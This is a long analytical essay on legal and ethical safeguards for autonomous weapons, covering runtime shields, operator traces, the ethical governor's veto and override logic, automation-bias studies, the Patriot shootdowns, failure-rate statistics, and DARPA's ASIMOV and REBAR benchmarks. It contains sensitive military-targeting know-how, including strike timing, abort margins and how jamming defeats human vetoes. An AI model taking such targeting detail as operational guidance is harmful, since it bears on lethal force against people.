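A shield against crashing can calculate its safety margin because instruments measure altitude, speed and g-force directly, and the mapped terrain does not move. No instrument measures whether a building is a military objective or how close an attack is to causing "excessive" civilian harm, so a shield cannot calculate a margin for these legal rules. It can enforce a 500-metre circle around a mapped hospital about as well as it enforces a minimum altitude, but it cannot enforce one around patients whose location nobody has mapped.

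People also move, so the safe set has to depend on a forecast of where they will go. A bomb dropped from 5,000 metres takes about 32 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. In that time the taxi near the convoy could start up and drive about 440 metres. To guarantee that no vehicle would enter the blast, the shield could allow a strike only if every road were clear for 440 metres beyond the danger radius, which would rule out most strikes near a town. In practice the shield would use probabilities, and somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

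Forecasts are useful when they are accurate. In one of GURU's simulations, an aircraft that steered only by the current positions of falling space debris turned away but still passed too close, while a planner that used the debris's future path kept its distance. The simulation gave that planner the true path, but a drone can only predict where a bus will go.

Designers of ground-collision systems have ranked avoiding needless interventions above preventing crashes, partly because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. A legal shield should normally reverse this order, because a needless intervention usually means a missed target, while a failure to intervene may kill civilians. Officers, like pilots, may still lose patience with a shield that keeps interrupting them.

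Holding fire is usually a safe replacement action, except when the robot is protecting people. Suppose an automatic gun is defending a ship against a missile 3 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, and a fishing boat drifts near the line of fire. The gun has ten seconds, and if it holds fire the crew may die. The law does not automatically require the gun to hold fire, because the risk to the boat may not be excessive compared with the military advantage of saving the ship. No replacement action is safe for everyone, so engineers can't write one into the shield without first judging whether that risk is excessive.

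A drone that attacks by crashing into its target and exploding has a similar problem in its last few seconds. If it is diving at 40 metres a second and needs 3 seconds to pull out, it has to abort at least 120 metres from the target. If it also takes a second to process each image, it can't abort in response to anything photographed closer than 160 metres. The camera gets its clearest view of the people around the truck after that point, when it is too late to pull out. Planners also have to decide where the drone will go if it aborts, since it will still be carrying explosives and its battery will be running down.

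For an unguided bomb, checking ends at release. Crews can sometimes steer a guided bomb onto empty ground while it falls. Designers who want the duty to cancel an attack to continue after release can choose a weapon that allows this and keep running the rules until the last moment when a diversion would work. Otherwise, the check at release has to cover the whole fall.

### Delay and lost communications

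A person watching by video can also call off an attack, but only after a delay. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the operator takes a second to react and the command takes half a second to return, the drone flies 80 metres in those two seconds. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, considered such delays fatal in battle generally. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." His example was combat between fighter aircraft, where tenths of a second can affect the outcome. Attacking a convoy parked beside a hospital seldom requires a decision that fast, and a drone that can circle can wait for an answer.

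Jamming turns delay into silence, and the design of the rule then determines the result. If the drone may strike unless an operator objects, jamming removes the objection and the strike goes ahead. If it may strike only with a recent permission, jamming stops it:

always (release → once within the last 10 s: permission received)

The second design is much safer for civilians, but it also gives the enemy an easy way to protect a convoy, which is why armies want drones that can finish an attack without a link. The drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off.

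Jamming can also affect satellite navigation, and therefore every rule about location. If the drone's estimate of its position drifts by 1 metre a second, the estimate could be wrong by 300 metres after five minutes. A shield that still used the 120-metre margin could let the drone fly over the hospital while recording that it had stayed outside the zone. The margin has to grow with the time since the last reliable fix, until the drone has no permitted targets left and must return home.

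GURU's simulator includes delayed messages, lost packets and areas without radio or satellite navigation, but Grosvenor and colleagues caution that these artificial faults do not realistically model jamming. Even a drone that handled these faults perfectly would be working from old information, so its orders would still need an expiry time.

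## What the operator can see and do

While the radio link works, software can show an operator the grounds for a proposed strike. Its records show exactly which rule determined the result and which facts the rule used. Any explanation of why the neural component reported those facts is an estimate, because nobody can determine the reasons by examining the network's weights.

### A trace for the convoy

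Suppose the operator has to approve each strike. The drone's controller proposes hitting the third truck in the convoy with a missile, the rules permit it, and the screen shows this trace:

| Entry | Result | Basis | Where the explanation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a military vehicle | Established | Network score 0.97, threshold 0.95 | At the score |
| The target is inside the permitted zone | Established | Map position, error up to 40 m | At the drone's position estimate |
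| The hospital is at least 500 m away | Established | Distance 560 m, error up to 40 m | At the map |
| Someone at the target is surrendering | Not detected | No such gesture in the last 2 seconds | At the network's output |
| Expected civilian casualties are within the limit | Established | Estimate 1 (the taxi), limit 2 | At the casualty estimate and the choice of limit |
| Legal rules and mission orders | Both passed | Versions approved before launch | At the people who approved them |

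The trace lets the operator use outside knowledge. If a radio message has just reported that the hospital's patients are now in the apartment building, the operator can see that the system checked the strike against the wrong building, and can stop the strike.

The trace helps much less with the first and fourth entries. An operator can see that the network scored the truck at 0.97, but not whether it responded to a gun mount or to a shadow. The surrender entry would look the same whether nobody had raised their arms or the network had missed a driver who had.

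Engineers can investigate a score by, for example, covering part of the image with a grey patch, running the network again and seeing how far the score falls. If covering the canvas over the truck's cargo bed lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.55, the network probably relied on the canvas. Repeating this across the image produces a map of the areas that affected the score, which the screen can show as a coloured overlay.

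The overlay can mislead. If the canvas and the heavy wheels are each enough for a high score, covering either one leaves the score near 0.97, so the overlay highlights neither, although the network used both. Even an overlay that correctly highlights the canvas does not show whether the network can distinguish an army truck's canvas from a farmer's. For an operator with seconds to decide, a sharp picture of the truck and the network's second-choice label are probably more useful.

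A veto is easier to explain than a permission because it takes only one failed rule. But once a prohibition blocks a strike, the ethical governor skips its later tests. An officer considering whether to override the veto on the cemetery strike would need to know whether the strike would also have failed the civilian harm test, and the governor's report would not show this.

### Accepting responsibility before launch

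Arkin and colleagues designed the responsibility advisor partly in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Their design requires people to accept responsibility explicitly, in advance and item by item.

The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, which the program checks against a server. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has already authorised. The program then shows the obligations in plain language, such as the order to engage enemy convoys, and the operator has to accept them one at a time. After each obligation, it shows related cases from the news, with the laws that applied. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility,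 and the program passes the rules to the governor.

The design handles obligations item by item because it lets only an obligation justify lethal force. Operators are supposed to know the standing prohibitions from their training. The design also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code.

The explanations must cover how the robot decides that someone is a combatant. Arkin and colleagues kept neural learning out of the ethical components, but a hybrid architecture uses it to supply the facts to which the legal rules are applied. An honest explanation of a neural component would have to give its error rate and the conditions in which engineers measured it. Without that figure, an operator who accepts "enemy convoys must be engaged" takes responsibility for the attack without knowing how often the robot mistakes buses for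 enemy convoys.

The prototype was only partly built. In a feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an untrained user and checked that the program displayed the right rules for two missions, the cemetery and one from a helicopter video in which a pilot is told to kill a wounded man. It did, but the researchers left it to later experiments to test whether operators who use the advisor obey the law more often. They may not, since a person who has ticked the same boxes before fifty missions may no longer read them.

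### Overriding a veto and overriding a permission

Arkin and colleagues let people reverse the governor's decision in either direction, but under very different conditions.

One operator can stop a permitted strike alone and immediately, as with an emergency stop. Firing despite a veto requires two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, to each send a separate coded message in the right order. Neither message may come from the robot. Before the override, the screen lists every prohibition the strike would violate, with the reasoning, and the operator has to check off each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The researchers doubted whether this kind of override should exist, noting that without it "the system can only err on the side of not firing."

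The asymmetry exists because one mistake is usually worse than the other. As with a runtime shield, wrongly holding fire usually only lets a target escape, unless the robot is defending people. If two officers wrongly override a veto, they may kill the people the rule was meant to protect.

Without an override, every false veto would be final for that mission. Officers may want to overrule a veto for different reasons. The rule may be only a policy from the rules of engagement, such as the ban on attacks outside the mission's boundaries, which a commander with the right authority can waive. A fact may be wrong, as when the map shows a hospital where there is a warehouse. Or the law may really forbid the strike. Arkin and colleagues considered allowing an override even then, citing Michael Walzer's view that a leader facing "imminent catastrophe" may break the rules of war and must bear the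 guilt. The law of armed conflict contains no such general exception. A separate procedure for each situation would be safer. A commander could waive a policy by amending the orders, an officer could correct a fact by entering the evidence for it, and no one could override the veto of an unlawful strike. After any such change, the software should rerun all the tests, since the governor may have stopped before reaching some of them.

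The published logic for overrides has a flaw of its own. It combines the governor's decision with the operator's in one formula:

final permission = governor's permission XOR override

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so switching on the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits a strike on the truck and the operator switches on the override to stop it. A school bus then pulls up, and the governor changes its permission to a veto. If the override is still on, the formula reverses the veto and enables the weapon. A separate two-key check might catch this, but a better formula avoids it:

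final permission = (governor's permission OR two-key override) AND NOT stop

With this version, a stop remains a stop whatever the governor does next.

The two-key rule for editing the stored law protects against a larger danger, because a changed constraint affects every later mission. Operators who trained before the change must be told of it and accept it in writing. Who holds the keys matters as much as how many people hold them. A superior may be a reasonable check on an operator, but few operators will refuse to turn their key after a superior has turned the other. Giving one key to a military lawyer outside the unit would make the second approval a stronger check.

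### When a lack of transparency breaks the law

No treaty requires a weapon's software to be explainable. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that existing law can still rule out a completely opaque weapon, one whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how they are connected. They reason that the law of armed conflict gives people duties before, during and after an attack that they cannot carry out without that knowledge.

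The table follows their account, with a separate row for the operator, whom they mostly treat together with the commander.

| Person | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Before the military adopts the weapon | How reliably it tells lawful from unlawful targets in its intended surroundings, and what it has learned wrongly |
| Commander | Before each mission | How this terrain, these bystanders and likely enemy countermeasures would change its behaviour |
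| Operator | Before each strike, if there is a link | Which facts the permission depends on, and how old they are |
| Investigator | After a suspected violation | What caused the result, and who could have foreseen it |

A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful in itself, so reviewers need evidence that it can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. That evidence is harder to get when the network is opaque, because reviewers cannot tell from a good test score whether it has learned to recognise tanks or the muddy ground they usually stand on.

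Commanders have to forecast civilian harm and military advantage. For that, they need a reasonable idea of how the weapon will behave in the planned conditions. Kwik and Van Engers do not think commanders need to understand the algorithm, and consider it unrealistic to expect a technical analysis when lives are at stake. Reviewers should pass on the weaknesses they found as simple restrictions, such as a ban on use in snow.

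Investigators have to find the cause of a violation so that the military can prevent another and, if necessary, prosecute someone. For many war crimes, the International Criminal Court requires at least that the accused knew the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who had no idea how the weapon worked could say that nobody could have known the result, so choosing an opaque weapon can protect the commander from conviction. Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem with an American trader who was convicted of market manipulation after witnesses testified that he had asked for software designed to do it. His intent would have been much harder to prove if the software had learned to manipulate the market on its own while maximising profit.

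They conclude that one could argue that a state cannot lawfully use fully opaque weapons. The word "fully" matters because the duties they describe depend on foreseeing what a weapon will do, and extensive testing can sometimes make that possible without explaining why the weapon does it. Testing can also meet their standard for commanders, which is an understanding of how inputs affect behaviour. The argument is strongest against a weapon used in conditions unlike its tests, where there are neither past results for those conditions nor an explanation of its behaviour.

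A readable rule component helps investigators most. If the convoy strike turns out to have hit an ambulance, they can tell from the trace within minutes whether a rule was badly written or the network mislabeled the vehicle. If the label was wrong, investigators can reproduce the mistake by running the network again on the same image, provided engineers froze the network before the mission. They can then alter the image to look for the cause. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records, so it has to transmit the trace and the image before impact, which it can't do if it is jammed.

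The rules do not make the whole machine transparent, though. Kwik and Van Engers judge opacity for the system as a whole, which can remain opaque even if people can interpret some of its parts. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) set a stricter standard. They want explainability and auditability to be requirements from the design stage, and regard models whose reasoning people cannot question as ill-suited to military decisions. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude most image-recognition networks, even those with rules around them.

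### Experiments on whether explanations help

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, a widely used scheme for deciding what an operator's screen should show. At the first level the software displays its goal and proposed action, at the second its reasons, and at the third the results it predicts. For the convoy, the three levels would show the proposed strike on truck 3, the trace, and the forecast of one civilian casualty.

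*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested three levels of transparency in a software agent that advised the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Participants played the operator, and the agent recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made the agent's advice wrong.

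Participants performed better with more transparency, trusted the system more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response times did not increase. This is encouraging for traces because the errors resembled the case of the relocated patients. Participants had information that the software lacked, and seeing its reasons could help them notice the gap. However, no real vehicles moved and nobody could be hurt.

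Later results are less consistent. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which Australian university students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. A program called the Recommender advised them and was wrong 20% of the time. The students had up to 24 seconds to decide in the first experiment and 30 in the second. They could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. With low transparency, they saw how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel and avoiding detection. With high transparency, they also saw its calculations.

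In the first experiment, with 73 students, high transparency raised the share of correct advice they accepted from 88% to 92%. It also made them more inclined to agree with the program overall, and it did not help them reject wrong advice, even though the errors were visible. When the program overlooked heavy rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. An operator could likewise look at a trace with a wrong label and miss the error.

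In one part of each experiment, the students could choose high transparency. They did so on only 41% of missions, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the second experiment, 21 of 88 students never chose it. Labelling a mission high-risk made no difference in the first experiment, though "risk" there meant losing part of a bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with their earlier studies and still found that transparency improved accuracy and trust while reducing decision time and workload. The evidence suggests that explanations help on average but cannot be relied on to expose the most serious mistakes.

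Showing the software's confidence seems to help less than showing its reasons. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants did a similar task with a program whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. Those who saw its confidence in each recommendation used it no more accurately than those who did not. A score of 0.97 beside "military vehicle" may therefore do little to help an operator decide when to doubt the label.

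Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because no alarm sounded. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both in future army officers. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course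 grade.

The paper's text and tables give different rates for how often people changed their answers, but in both, the cadets did so about 60% as often as the civilians. The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

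The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the difference in how the groups responded to advice may reflect skill at the task. The experimenters also randomised whether the advice was correct, so advice from the "extensively tested" source was no more reliable than the rest. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, and officers would presumably do the same with a weapon whose manufacturer overstated its testing.

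### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two incidents during the invasion of Iraq show what supervising an automated weapon can be like in combat. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. In April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

The Patriot system used explicit criteria for flight behaviour to classify what its radar detected. It classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic request for the jet to identify itself as friendly and received no reply, probably because of a fault on board. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

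A British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence, but it criticised those rules and the classification criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they could have been limited to those Iraq was thought to have. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. They also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the air traffic. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

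The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the Patriot's use in the war. It described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software, and called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, false alarms would outnumber real missiles even if the false alarm rate were very low.

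A perfect trace would not have saved the Tornado, because it would have accurately listed a flight path that matched the criteria and an identification request with no answer. The Patriot crew needed to know how often friendly jets matched those criteria. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot incidents for this reason. Too little work had gone into finding the system's weaknesses during design, so nobody could warn the operators about them. A trace could include such a warning, for example by showing how often each entry had been wrong in similar conditions.

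More human judgment does not always prevent such errors. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under stress and shot it down. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses two failures in which people made the decisions throughout. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, and one investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a fixed building that planners had ample time to study. The paper argues that the right amount of human control depends on how uncertain the target is.

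### Approving one shot or a whole mission

An operator who approves a single strike can look at a picture of the truck, read the trace and ask the drone to circle again. A commander who approves a whole mission has no trace to read, because the drone has not yet proposed a strike. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, points out that people will often not know which object the weapon will attack, or where or when, and in some cases will not know why.

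Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If it passed ten school buses for every armoured vehicle, it would attack about as many school buses as armoured vehicles. More careful wording of the rules would not change that, but the commander could keep the drone 500 feet from schools, fit a smaller warhead, and send it at night, when the buses are empty. Trumbull argues that the commander could then use the weapon lawfully without knowing exactly where it would strike.

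This works only if the commander knows about the buses. To approve a mission, the commander therefore needs error rates from testing for each kind of object in the area. Approving a shot depends more on the picture and the age of the facts. The responsibility advisor gives the operator none of this information. It presents the rules before launch, and after launch the governor decides on each strike unless someone intervenes.

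The two kinds of approval also become harder to tell apart as the pace increases. If software proposes 60 strikes an hour to one operator, the operator has a minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and select targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

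Evidence from combat is disputed. Assaad and Dorsey cite reports that Israeli systems generating large numbers of targets in Gaza contributed to greater civilian harm, and they call for safeguards so that people under time pressure can still question or override a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong. They also think the use of Lavender, one of these systems, reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

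An army could measure the problem in its own units during exercises. Instructors could mix in proposals with a known fault, such as a truck whose picture clearly shows a red cross, and count how many the operators reject at different numbers of proposals per hour. If operators reject far fewer of the faulty proposals once they receive more than ten proposals an hour, an operator who receives sixty is no longer checking individual shots, and the commander should plan the mission on the assumption that nobody is checking them.

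## Testing the system and reviewing it as a weapon

Before an army fields a drone with a hybrid architecture, engineers have to show how well it works and lawyers have to decide whether the army may use it. The drone's rule component and neural component need different evidence. Engineers can prove that the rule component follows its specification in every case the specification covers, but they can only sample the neural component's behaviour or set bounds on it that hold under certain assumptions.

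### What a proof covers

A rule component with 20 yes-or-no predicates has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million. A computer can try them all in seconds and confirm that the program never permits a strike when a prohibition is true. This is a simple form of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise written specification. Rules about time and distance produce too many cases to list, so engineers use a theorem prover or a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach.

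Such a proof would have exposed the missing branch in the ethical governor's main listing, which let a strike go ahead after the search for a tolerable weapon had failed. But a proof only checks the program against its specification, so it cannot show that the specification omits something, such as the required warning to a hospital that is being misused.

The proof also takes the facts as given. False permissions have two sources:

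false permissions = errors in the rules + correct rules applied to wrong facts

Suppose a controller proposes strikes on 1,000 ambulances. The network labels 30 of them as military trucks, and the rules permit those strikes. A programming error permits another 2, so the rate of false permissions is 3.2%. Proving that the code implements the rules correctly would require fixing that error, which would lower the rate to 3.0%. Lowering it further would require giving the rules more accurate information about the targets.

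Engineers can prove some things about networks too. For a particular photograph of an ambulance, software can sometimes prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 2% would never change the network's label to "military truck". This proof covers only images almost identical to the photograph. Engineers can't prove that a network labels every ambulance correctly, because nobody can define an ambulance in pixels. Most of the evidence about the network therefore has to come from trials.

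### Three divided by n

Suppose engineers run n independent trials, each with a protected vehicle in view, and the drone has the same probability p of a false permission in each. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

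| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

300 test runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%. If one run fails, engineers need about 475 runs in total to support the same figure. Even at a 1% failure rate, a fleet that proposed strikes on 2,000 protected vehicles during a campaign could wrongly attack 20 of them, which would be consistent with its test results.

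Only trials in which a false permission could occur count towards n. If 300 runs include 15 with an ambulance, a bus or another protected object in view, the bound is about 18%. Trials also stop counting once engineers have used them to fix the network. If a team retrains after each failure and repeats the same 300 scenes until none fails, it has shown only that the network can learn those scenes.

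The automatic ground-collision system for fighter jets made 1,670 test recoveries without a failure. If the tests were independent, they support a failure rate below about 0.18%. Engineers could run that many because a recovery takes seconds and requires only terrain to fly toward. Realistic trials with surrendering soldiers are much harder to stage.

### Why variants of one scene count for less

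Simulators make trials cheap, and software can produce thousands of versions of a scene by changing the rain, the light and the drone's altitude. But if the network mistakes one model of ambulance for a truck, it will probably do so in most versions, and if it recognises that model, most versions will be clean. Statisticians allow for this with an approximate correction:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

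Here m is the number of versions of each scene, and ρ (rho) measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 300 runs come from 10 scenes with 30 versions each and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 10 trials, and the bound is about 26%. When every run is clean, engineers cannot estimate ρ from the results, so they have to assume a value.

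The correction still assumes that the simulator's scenes are a fair sample of what the drone will meet. The drone could commit no violations in ten thousand versions of the convoy scene because the patients are inside the mapped hospital in every one. Those tests would provide no evidence about how it would behave after staff move the patients to the apartment building. An enemy also looks for situations the designers did not think of, so the failure rate in war may be higher than in even a large and varied set of simulations.

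### The ASIMOV programme

DARPA's ASIMOV programme funds research on whether simulated tests can measure a weapon's ability to follow legal and ethical rules. In the call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for benchmarks that measure the ethical difficulty of a military task and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform it. The programme does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them.

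DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. In the first, contractors would break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a test can measure, and build a simulator to generate scenes. In the second, they would add harder scenes, including enemies who fake protected status, and compare the simulated sensor data with data from the field. The weapon software under test would need "test ports" that give the benchmark access to intermediate steps as well as final decisions. In a hybrid architecture, those steps would include the predicates.

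The numerical targets apply to the benchmark itself. Coverage is the share of cases it can score, with a target of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how consistently it scores slightly different versions of a case, with targets of 68% and 95%. A benchmark could meet these targets and still give dangerous drones high scores, because neither coverage nor repeatability measures whether the scores are correct.

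DARPA's programme examines how a weapon reasons about difficult attacks and leaves the accuracy of object detection to others. Separating the two helps engineers locate a fault. But in a hybrid architecture, engineers can already check the explicit reasoning by proof, while errors such as mislabelling an ambulance come from object detection, which the programme leaves out. A military would have to combine the results for reasoning and detection to know how often the whole drone was wrong.

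In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

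### A published test result

The only detailed test result that appears to come from this effort is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026). The paper does not mention ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, several of the researchers are at Kitware, and the method uses the programme's five principles and its test ports.

The team tested software for a simulated four-rotor drone that searches an area and reports targets such as a mobile radar. They broke the five principles down into 135 observables, facts a computer can read from the simulation's records. They then ran the simulation in 215 set-ups. The drone classified military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission, but it seldom passed the test of not marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

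A test of detection alone would have missed this fault, because the drone could recognise bystanders but did not take them into account. The software's design may explain why. The paper lists three conditions for engaging a target (a sufficient detection score, views from several angles and a consistent label), and none of them concerns bystanders. A lawyer could have found the fault by reading that list, without a simulation, and an explicit rule might have fixed it.

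The 215 set-ups also show the problem with variants. The paper lists values for four settings (direction of approach, concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians), which allow only 72 combinations.

Under REBAR's scoring rules, failing an observable can raise a drone's score. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score for a group of them is the lowest difficulty among those it passed. A second number, called confidence, is the share of observables it passed. In the paper's example, three observables have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100% confidence. A drone that fails only the easiest scores 50 with about 67% confidence.

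Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep difficulty and success separate, and it causes no harm if people always read both numbers. But an officer who compared two drones by score alone could choose the worse one. The confidence figure can also mislead, because it averages unlike things. If a group contains 100 observables and the drone always fails the one about bystanders but passes the other 99, its confidence is still 99%.

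### The ethics knowledge graph

Another team includes Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and Alan Wagner, who worked with him on the responsibility advisor. Its other members, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman, work at Lockheed Martin, one of the seven contractors. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a method that is still under development and reports no test results. The paper has no printed date, but it was probably written in 2025, because its DARPA contract number belongs to the American fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024.

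The method starts with an assurance case, an argument that safety engineers use to connect a broad claim to specific evidence. Here, the broad claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can test that directly, so the team divides it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles, and keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough to check against something observable. They store the claims and evidence as a linked network, which the team calls an ethics knowledge graph.

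For the convoy, one branch might run as follows:

1. The drone acts ethically.
2. It acts responsibly.
3. It does not attack protected buildings.
4. It rejects every release position from which the blast would reach the hospital.
5. The simulator's log shows the distance between each chosen position and the hospital.

A reader can follow this argument and dispute any step, but will find it much harder to notice a missing branch. Every claim in the graph can be true and the drone can still bomb patients in the apartment building if nobody considered that patients might be there.

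Three scores then feed into the final result. *Ethical difficulty* describes the task. The example is the governor's old scene of attacking a convoy beside a hospital. *Ethical capability* describes the weapon based on its design, stated abilities and test records. The team sets both scores before any simulation starts. *Ethical activity* describes what the weapon does in the simulator across many variations of the task, and can differ between runs. It is based on observables that cover what the weapon senses, how it interprets the scene and how it decides whether to attack.

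The paper gives no formula for combining the three, so nobody can tell whether thorough paperwork could make up for poor behaviour in the simulator, which a sensible formula would not allow.

The result is an autonomy readiness level for each of the five principles, made up of a number and sometimes letters. For "responsible", 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means minimal compliance with the law, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that baseline. The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond the law:

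| Letter | Ability |
|---|---|
| A | Double intention: deliberately reducing civilian casualties and accepting the cost |
| B | Honour: for example, choosing a more honourable form of attack |
| C | "Jus ad Bellum assurance" |
| D | Reasoning about context, to help people with difficult choices |

A drone might therefore rate 2A for "responsible". The letter C is puzzling because it refers to *jus ad bellum*, the law on whether a state may go to war, which no drone can assess from its sensors. The term may be a slip for *jus post bellum*, which concerns the aftermath of war. The paper lists *jus post bellum* among its ethical topics, with the example of an attack that is legal but creates a new generation of enemies.

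### Whether a score above "legal" means anything

An attack is either lawful or unlawful, so "twice as legal" has no meaning in law. A higher number could measure something else, such as fewer false permissions or fewer expected casualties, but Arkin and colleagues do not specify what the percentages are percentages of. Suppose one drone rarely mistakes ambulances for trucks but carries a large bomb, and another makes the mistake more often but carries a small one. The first would rank higher if the number measured false permissions, but the second could rank higher if it measured expected casualties.

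The letter A overlaps with the baseline because Article 57 already requires all feasible precautions. A drone that makes no effort to reduce casualties should therefore score 0, not a plain 1. Only reductions beyond what is feasible in the legal sense would earn the letter, and someone would have to decide what counts as feasible.

Even a score of 1 is hard to assign to a machine, because the law applies to each attack separately. Arkin and colleagues partly allow for this by scoring a proposed use of the weapon. But each use covers many simulated attacks, and 999 lawful strikes do not compensate for one on a hospital. A percentage is clear when the report states what was measured and under what conditions, as in "the rate of false labels on ambulances in daylight was half the maximum the reviewer accepted". A commander could use that sentence to plan a mission, and converting it to a score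 of 2 would only remove information.

### The weapons review

When a state party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a drone must do this itself, even if the seller's government has already done so. The article does not bind the United States, but American policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

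The treaty does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. A reviewer usually starts with the weapon's design and intended use, then asks whether a specific treaty bans it, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The reviewer also asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The reviewer may approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions.

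For an artillery shell, the review can largely stop there, because an officer will judge each attack later. A hybrid system makes some of those judgments in software, so the reviewer has to examine how it makes them.

| What the reviewer needs | Example for the convoy drone | Change that should reopen the review |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Attacks on military trucks outside towns, by day | Use in towns or at night, or a new type of target |
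| Error rates for each environment | How often it labels ambulances, buses and taxis as military trucks in dust, snow and clear weather | A retrained network, a new camera or a new enemy disguise |
| The rule base | Every rule, its legal source and its treatment of missing facts | A new exception or a rewritten legal rule |
| Definitions of the predicates | Which network output and threshold establish "military vehicle" | A different threshold or set of labels |
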